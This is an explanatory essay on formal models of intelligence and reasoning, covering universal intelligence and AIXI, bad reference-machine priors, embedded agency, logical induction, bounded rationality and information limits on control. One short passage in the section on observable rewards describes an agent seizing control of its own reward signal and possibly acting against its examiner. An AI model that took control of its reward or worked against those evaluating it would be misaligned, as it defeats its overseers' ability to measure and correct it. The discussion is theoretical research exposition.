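The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward. They can still involve chance, because a program can calculate the probabilities of a fair coin flip without being able to predict the result. Legg and Hutter defend the restriction by pointing out that no known law of physics violates it.

Each environment μ has a weight of 2 to the power of −K(μ), where K(μ) is its description complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. Every extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is justified by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and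 gives 58, but people who set intelligence tests mark 58 as wrong. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simplest explanation too.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, any policy succeeds in it, however complex it is.

Together these terms give an agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

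Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

### Three environments and two agents

Suppose there are only three environments. The first gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The second is a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward but lets the agent slide down, which gives more reward than resting at the bottom. The third is chess. The first two are Legg and Hutter's examples. One agent is a chess specialist, and the other is a simple learner that remembers its last two moves and plans two moves ahead. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real environments would take far more bits to describe.

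| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist's score is 0.4/8 + 0.3/32 + 1.0/1,024, or about 0.060. The learner's is 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.119, nearly twice as high. With equal weights, the specialist would score higher, averaging 0.57 against the learner's 0.50.

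Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue similarly. They rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation, because the table helps at least a little in almost every environment.

### No free lunch

Equal weights aren't possible in the full definition, because there are infinitely many environments and the weights would add up to infinity. Even with finitely many environments, equal weights would make intelligence useless. David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorems* show that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

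For example, suppose the world is a sequence of three bits, and an agent sees the first two and has to predict the third. An agent that always predicts a repeat of the second bit is right in four of the eight possible worlds (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always predicts a change is right in the other four. No rule can do better, because each pair of opening bits is followed by a 0 in one world and a 1 in another.

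Now suppose the two constant sequences, 000 and 111, have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. Predicting a repeat is now better than predicting a change, because it succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or 2/3, rather than 1/3.

Critics argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume a uniform distribution, which their measure doesn't use. The reply is correct, but the theorems fail to apply only because Legg and Hutter assume that simple patterns deserve more weight. In a world with no patterns, the agent with the highest score would do no better than chance.

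Unless environments are weighted, very little separates good policies from bad ones. Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, however foolish. If another policy ever makes a different choice, some computable environment gives the maximum reward forever after the first policy's choice and no reward after the other's.

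### How AIXI predicts, plans and acts

AIXI's name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for a weighted mixture of all computable environments. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in this mixture. A policy's expected reward in the mixture is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments, which is its universal intelligence, Υ. AIXI therefore has the highest universal intelligence of any policy.

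At each step, AIXI goes through the same three stages:

1. It predicts. It discards every environment that contradicts what it has seen, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest by how well they predicted it.
2. It plans. It considers every sequence of actions and responses up to the end of its planning period, and works out the expected total reward of each possible next action, assuming that it will also choose well later.
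3. It acts. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and starts again.

For example, suppose that two hypotheses remain and AIXI has two buttons. The white button always gives half a point. The red button always gives a full point under one hypothesis, which takes 5 bits to describe, and never gives anything under the other, which takes 3 bits. The hypotheses have weights of 1/32 and 1/8, so the red button has a 1 in 5 chance of being the better one.

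With a single press left, AIXI presses white, because white's expected reward is 0.5 points and red's is 0.2. With ten presses left, pressing only white earns 5 points. If AIXI tries red once, it has a 1 in 5 chance of earning 10 points and a 4 in 5 chance of earning nothing on that press and 4.5 points from white afterwards. The average is 5.6 points, so AIXI tries red. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it experiments whenever it expects the information to gain more points than the experiment loses. An agent that already knew which hypothesis was true would average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points, which is 0.4 more than AIXI averages without that knowledge.

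### What AIXI knows and doesn't know

AIXI is therefore not omniscient. It doesn't know which environment it is in and has to learn from experience, and learning this way can be fatal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man gives a player $10 for every yes but, without warning, shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, for the same reason that the pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées acted rationally.

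*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI gets the highest average reward across environments, using the weights in the formula, but not the highest reward in every environment. Agents that start with knowledge of a particular environment can easily beat it there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would begin without any knowledge of roads. Comparing it with a car that has already been trained isn't quite fair. Genewein and colleagues recommend giving AIXI the same training data before comparing it with a trained system, though even then a specialised system might do better on a narrow set of tests.

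AIXI is in effect logically omniscient, at least about everything that affects its rewards. It has to know what every possible program would output in order to predict, and it has to follow every branch of the future in order to plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares agents of this kind to Alexei, a video-game player who can hold every possible game in his head. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he knows exactly what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game. Similarly, once AIXI was sure of the rules of chess, it would need no further thought or experience to know whether White can force a win.

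No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, however long it runs, because there is no general method for finding out whether a program will ever produce an answer. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily.

The score doesn't require any of this from the agents it ranks. An agent that acts at random has a universal intelligence score, and so does a person. Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program can store a table of AIXI's moves for a long enough opening period, after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. The program wouldn't have to work anything out, although whoever compiled the table would need AIXI's abilities. Legg and Hutter would call such a program intelligent,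 since they care only about what an agent can do.

Measuring an agent's universal intelligence requires far more knowledge than the agent needs. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because description complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated programs. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a guide, with AIXI at the top of the scale and superintelligence somewhere below it. They say a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, but would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

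### A badly chosen reference machine

Description complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose the machine in the three-environment example had a built-in instruction for chess but no easy way to express alternation, so that chess took 3 bits and alternation took 10. The specialist would then score 0.135 and the learner 0.032, which reverses their order.

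Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence and expected its effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But the 7-bit difference in this example changes a weight by a factor of 128.

Leike and Hutter showed how bad the effect can be. They choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and build a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to "hell", where every reward is zero forever. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

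For example, they can make hell 100 times as likely as the usual mixture. AIXI then expects at most about 0.0099 of the maximum reward if it disobeys, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience never corrects the mistake while AIXI obeys, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the usual mixture until AIXI disobeys.

An AIXI with such a prior can do worse than chance. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow that policy, while random guessing would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the examiner uses a different reference machine, a result they title "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Conversely, there are reference machines for which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric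 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

A defender can reasonably answer that nobody would choose such a strange machine, but a rule for excluding strange machines is hard to find. One could require that ordinary programs run on the new machine with little translation, but the machine in the example with hell would pass, because 7 extra bits are enough. One could also require a short translation in the opposite direction, but doing nothing is a very simple dogma and adds little to the length. Both tests also need an ordinary machine for comparison, and somebody has to choose that one too. Markus Müller looked for the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, and proved that his method gives no answer.

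More exploration would help AIXI escape a bad prior. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp that explores enough to approach the best possible average performance, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it has to try actions that it knows are probably disastrous. It can also satisfy the formal requirement by falling into a trap where all rewards are low, because no agent could do better from there.

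These results show that universal intelligence is not the absolute scale Legg and Hutter wanted in place of IQ. They also show that unlimited reasoning power doesn't guarantee success. The dogmatic AIXI makes no logical errors but still behaves stupidly, because it starts with a bad prior and never gathers the evidence that would correct it.

### Rewards the agent can observe

The formula counts only reward that the agent receives as a signal, but many goals don't come with one. A woman may want her grandchildren to be happy after her death, for example, and she will never receive a signal of whether they are. An agent that pursued such a goal brilliantly would get no credit for it. Kosoy's alternative avoids this by considering whatever utility function best explains the agent's behaviour.

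An agent whose goal conflicts with the reward signal does even worse. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that tries to get as *little* reward as possible. The twin's task is exactly as hard as AIXI's, since subtracting every reward from 1 turns either agent into the other. But the twin has the lowest universal intelligence of any agent, below one that acts at random. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's own goals, the two should have the same score.

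An agent might also seize control of its reward signal. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of what has happened, and that humans make this interpretation internally. A perfect agent with complete control over its reward would always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that examined the environment and rewarded the agent, but for simplicity they make this system part of the environment. This is adequate for a test run by an outside examiner, but it ignores what a very capable agent might do to the examiner.

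### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula treats the agent and the environment as separate things that only exchange signals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. Nothing in the game can change how the player chooses. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so events in the world can damage, copy or modify the system.

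Demski and Garrabrant call an agent that is part of its world an *embedded agent*, and they contrast one such agent, Emmy, with Alexei. Emmy has no clear boundary across which signals pass. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete and accurate model of it, and the true description of her world isn't among the hypotheses she considers. She can think about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and some of those parts may work against her.

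Self-knowledge causes problems even in very simple choices. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows its own program, it may be able to work out that it will take the $10. It then assigns zero probability to taking the $5, so calculating what to expect if it takes the $5 means dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $5 brings $5 and that taking the $10 brings nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. AIXI never faces this problem, because its own choices are not among the facts it reasons about.

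Other agents cause a related difficulty. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. In such a world, its predictions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate. Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work, because if each agent adds the other's policy to its list, both agents' beliefs and therefore their policies change, and the lists are out of date again. Theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*, because each agent needs to give the truth some positive probability.

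### Agents that include themselves

In 2015 and 2016, researchers found one solution, a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. An AIXI with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle more closely the longer it runs.

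Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct method, *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions and the environment's responses as a single sequence. They proved that in one very simple environment, where the reward always equals the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions after which joint AIXI still fails to learn this rule. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions. A standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to one allows it to learn any environment without randomness.

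*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent as well as its surroundings. Such an agent starts out uncertain about its own behaviour and learns about it by watching what it does. It also tends to expect similar agents to behave similarly, because a universe with two copies of the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

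This changes what the ideal agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, each should defect. An agent of the new kind treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it can cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since neither copy's choice *causes* the other's. Meulemans and colleagues believe it is, but their theory assumes that answer by treating actions as evidence.

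*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an ideal agent doesn't need a model of its environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random. In the long run it comes as close to the best possible performance as its designer chooses. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent that never acts at random cannot be sure of getting within a quarter of the maximum reward in every computable environment. The proof for AIQI requires the correct predictor to be among those it considers. That predictor depends on AIQI's own behaviour, so the grain of truth problem returns, and Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle.

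These newer agents need less separation from the world than AIXI does, and those of Meulemans and colleagues even have to learn about themselves. But they still have unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main serious limitation of the version with a reflective oracle. An agent that can already calculate everything has no reason to want a faster way of thinking, so, as they also note, it is unclear how such an agent would improve itself.

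## Good reasoning with limited computation

People and computers often have to act before they can finish a calculation, so they have to guess the result. AIXI is an ideal with unlimited computation and never has to guess, so it doesn't show how to guess well. Researchers have therefore looked for standards that a limited machine can meet.

### Why probability theory requires logical omniscience

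*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows exactly what program a computer is running but not what it will output. No amount of thinking will help if the output depends on a coin toss the person didn't see, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the person only has to do the calculation.

Probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. The standard axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out, give every logical truth a probability of 1. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true. A statement can't be less probable than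 one that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Most people would give a remote digit of pi a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this seems reasonable even though nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often. The theory's advice is also wasteful. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, observes that it would require someone betting on a remote digit to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

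A common argument for the axioms also requires logical omniscience. A bookmaker can lead people whose probabilities break the axioms into accepting a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every possible bookmaker. Hacking and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, therefore wanted a weaker requirement.

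### The best program for the machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. A perfectly rational agent doesn't need to be omniscient, but it must finish every calculation instantly. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. The program could first work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

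Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, judges programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments it will face:

best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine M can run

Here V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the set of environments E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results in tournaments against human grandmasters. Unlike perfect play, that program's performance is achievable by definition.

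One of their examples has a deadline that is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds. The program can use three rules, and the quality of a rule is the expected reward from following its answer:

| Rule | Time needed | Quality | Average reward if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

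The slow rule gives the best answers but has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. The medium rule averages 0.25, and no sequence of rules does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule would average 0.455 and the medium rule 0.375, so the best program depends on the machine. It also depends on the environment. If the deadline always came after exactly ten seconds, the slow rule would be best on either machine.

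Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. A sequence of neural networks, run quickest first, did about 7% better than the best single network at the ideal speed of six letters a minute, without needing extra computing power.

A bounded-optimal program may know very little, but designing one is difficult because the designer has to know what environments it will face and find the best program among an enormous number. Russell and Subramanian managed this only for very simple agents. Their definition also doesn't determine what probability a reasoner should give to a digit it hasn't calculated.

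### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical induction*, a theory that Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI, does address the digit. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that opens every day, forever. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and has to buy and sell at them, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-proving process adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

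Each trader is a computer program that uses the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell each day. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it makes 50 cents a day from then on.

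Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without learning which statements are true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Buying one of each costs 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 whichever statement is true.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion is the Dutch book requirement with a limit on the bookmaker's computing power.

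It isn't obvious that any reasoner can meet the criterion, because prices must account for trades that depend on prices. One example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the statement is false and they should sell. No price would work if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling.

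Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, which includes more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this combined trader has no reason to trade. They prove that the result is a logical inductor.

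When a logical inductor is given a new version of the paradoxical statement every day, its prices approach 50 cents. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you think the following claim is: "You will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. Your probability would stay so close to 80% that you couldn't tell whether the scanner would read it as above or below.

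### Betting on a digit of pi

Suppose that each day brings a new statement that a very remote digit of pi, which will take a long time to calculate, is a 7. If the reasoner keeps pricing these statements at 6 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait for the answer, and then buy a share in the latest statement. After 100 purchases, the trader has spent $6. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, it has received about $10, a profit of about $4. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited, but its profits keep growing.

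If the price is 14 cents, the trader can sell shares instead. A logical inductor's prices for new statements must therefore approach 10 cents. Each price moves to zero or $1 once the digit is known.

Neither the reasoner nor the trader has to know any of the digits in advance. The proof assumes that the 7s in pi appear random, in the sense that no efficient method can pick out positions where they are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove this. But if such a method existed, traders could use it to make money until the prices reflected it.

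### What logical inductors learn, and when

Similar arguments show that the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability. They are $1 for provable statements, $0 for disprovable ones, and somewhere in between for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved.

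Consistent final probabilities alone are not much of an achievement. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) describes one way to get them, which is to choose a complete theory of arithmetic, one that settles every statement, and give the statements in it a probability of 1 and all others 0. A computer can approach these probabilities by repeatedly revising its guesses, although it can't always tell when a guess is final. But a reasoner whose guesses were always 0 or 1 would never give the digit a probability of 10%.

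Logical inductors are more useful because they can learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program would prove it for any particular input, but that might take millions of days. A logical inductor learns the pattern from the easier cases. As n grows, the probability it gives on day n that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n approaches 1, however long the program would take to run. Its separate probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to about 1, even when it can't predict which output is correct.

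Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated in the sense that, of the statements they give a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that this proportion settles down as the number of statements grows. It might not. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is assigned a remote digit of pi, with all its statements true if the digit is even and false if it is odd. Then 50% is a sensible probability for each new statement, but after a long block of true ones, most of the statements so far will be true and the reasoner will look badly calibrated.

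These guarantees apply only in the long run, which is a serious weakness. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if someone sets all its prices to zero on day 23, or if its prices are nonsense for the first billion days. So even if we know that a system is a logical inductor, we can't infer anything about how good its answers will be on any particular day.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful, since it has to work out how an ever-growing collection of traders would respond to different prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't select which questions are worth thinking about, either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

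### From beliefs to decisions

An agent could use logical uncertainty when deciding whether to trust another program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. FairBot has a limited budget for finding a proof and either succeeds or fails, so it has no way to be only fairly confident that the other program will cooperate. Logical induction offers degrees of confidence, but turning them into good decisions is difficult because an agent that simply maximises expected utility needs reliable beliefs about what would happen if it took actions it never takes.

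Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the idea of competition to decisions directly. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but it doesn't find out what the other options would have paid. It considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward. The agent also estimates its own reward. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements:

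- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent can choose in every round between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a new remote binary digit of pi, either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory implies only that it should calculate the digit. The new theory also gives guidance when the agent can't predict the digits. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises 0.6. Because the promise always holds, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate its own reward to be at least 0.6. The agent isn't allowed to overestimate, so it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't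 predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to learn to take the certain reward.

Now suppose the certain reward is only 0.3. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Tests of this hypothesis give an average reward of 0.5, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent must learn to bet on the digit.

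Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent, which holds an auction among its hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than it can afford. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time and soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so that none is excluded forever, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, but except in trivial cases it can't manage with the same amount.

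In some problems, logical omniscience is contradictory as well as unrealistic. Suppose an agent can take either a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 or a box, which contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and is empty otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always makes the best choice would know what its program was going to choose. If it was going to take the 0.5, the box would contain 1 and would be the better choice. If it was going to take the box, the box would be empty and the 0.5 would be better. Either choice would be the worse one, so no such agent can exist. When the choice is repeated, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round.

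When two of these agents play against each other, they may learn to cooperate even though each is only trying to maximise its reward in the current round. But they may also settle on almost any other pattern that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation. Like logical induction, it also doesn't describe how well an agent will do the first time it faces a problem. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could be used in practice to work out what odds to accept on a single unproved conjecture.

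### Choosing the competitors

Each of these standards requires that no competitor in a particular class can systematically beat the reasoner, not that the reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

| Standard | Competitors | What counts as beating the reasoner | When the standard applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | All programs the same machine can run | Higher expected utility in the given environments | From the start |
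| Logical induction | All efficiently computable traders | Unlimited profit at limited risk | In the long run |
| Bounded inductive rationality | All hypotheses in a chosen set | Continually promising more than the agent's estimate, without tests that discredit the promises | In the long run |

The traditional Dutch book argument has the same form, but its competitors include bookmakers who know any logical fact they need, so it requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that restricting their traders to faster programs would give reasoners that run faster but are "dumber". At the other extreme, if the hypotheses in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory include everything a computer can calculate, no computer can run the agent, except in trivial cases.

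Calling a system a good reasoner in this sense is therefore informative only if one also says what it is competing against. A system that no simple program can exploit might still reason much worse than a person.

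## How much an optimiser has to know

A safe has 1,024 possible codes and allows one attempt. A burglar who knows nothing about the code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening it. If she learns that the code is an even number, 512 codes remain and her chance doubles. Each further fact that halves the remaining codes doubles her chance again, so ten such facts in total, or 10 bits, guarantee success.

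| Bits known | Codes left | Chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a burglar has one try at a safe with 1,024 possible codes. If the default is a random code, opening the safe takes 10 bits of optimisation power, and she needs 10 bits of information about the code to be sure of opening it. She doesn't need to know who owns the safe or how the lock works, and an omniscient burglar would do no better. Later bits help more because each one doubles her chance of success. The first adds about a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds 50 points.

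### What sensors add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on what a controller can do with the information it gathers. Their theorem, from 2000, is about reducing uncertainty about a system's state, which they measure by its entropy in bits. The theorem is:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's action. ΔH is the entropy the controller removes, so if entropy falls from 5 bits to 2, ΔH is 3 bits. ΔH_blind is the most that any controller without sensors could remove. I(X; C), the *mutual information*, is the average number of bits someone would learn about the state by seeing the controller's action. A controller with sensors can therefore beat the best blind controller by at most one bit for each bit of information it has about the system.

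Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either leave it alone or press a switch that reverses it. A blind controller achieves nothing, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the controller does. A controller with a light sensor can press the switch only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off. The sensor supplies 1 bit of information and the controller removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits.

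The sensor would be unnecessary if the controller had a second switch that always turned the lamp off. ΔH_blind would then be 1 bit, and the controller could remove all the uncertainty without any information about the lamp's state.

*Proof Explained* justifies the theorem by considering only the occasions when the controller took one particular action, such as pressing the switch. On those occasions the controller did what a blind controller that always presses the switch would have done, so it removed at most ΔH_blind of uncertainty. Its advantage was that it faced a narrower range of starting states, which reduces the starting uncertainty by I(X; C) bits on average.

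An onlooker can use the theorem in reverse to infer the least a controller must know from how much uncertainty it removes, but this minimum can be far below what the controller actually knows. In one example, a computer picks a random string of five bits and the controller enters a string of its own. If the two match, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's string. A blind controller, which sees none of the computer's bits, can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth removes 2.17 bits, so the onlooker can infer only that it has at least 1.17 bits of information, although it actually has 4.

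A small change to the rules makes information more valuable. Suppose a wrong guess now produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks between just two strings. A controller that sees which one it picked always gets 00000, so the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which raises the uncertainty to about 3.5 bits, so one bit of information makes a difference of about 3.5 bits.

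This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_blind is the most entropy a blind controller could remove from *any* starting distribution. If the computer could only ever pick one string, a blind controller would always match it, so ΔH_blind is zero and the controller that can see removes 1 bit more.

### When the target is a preferred outcome

Touchette and Lloyd describe reducing entropy as a prerequisite of control, but control also requires getting the system into the right state. In Yudkowsky's example of a switch that saves or destroys the world, a controller that always destroys the world removes as much uncertainty as one that always saves it.

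If an agent wants one particular outcome, seeing *k* bits can make it at most 2^*k* times as likely to succeed. Without seeing the bits, the agent could guess them and act as if the guess were right, and the guess would have a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being right. The burglar reaches this limit, since ten bits multiply her chance by 2^10, or 1,024.

*Do-Divergence* derives a related limit for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches gas molecules and sorts them. The paper compares the demon with a blind version that takes the same mix of actions without looking. The mutual information between the demon's observations and its actions limits how far their results can differ.

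John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation could unlock, and conjectured that the answer was one. He measured optimisation by how well an agent can bring about a randomly chosen goal it is given. The score is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

A counterexample emerged from the replies. Suppose a machine will print any million-bit message if the user also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise prints 0. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so it averages about a billionth of a bit, while an agent that knows it scores a million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimisation. In another version, the machine accepts either only even-numbered or only odd-numbered messages, and learning which, a single bit, roughly doubles the score from half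 a million bits to a million.

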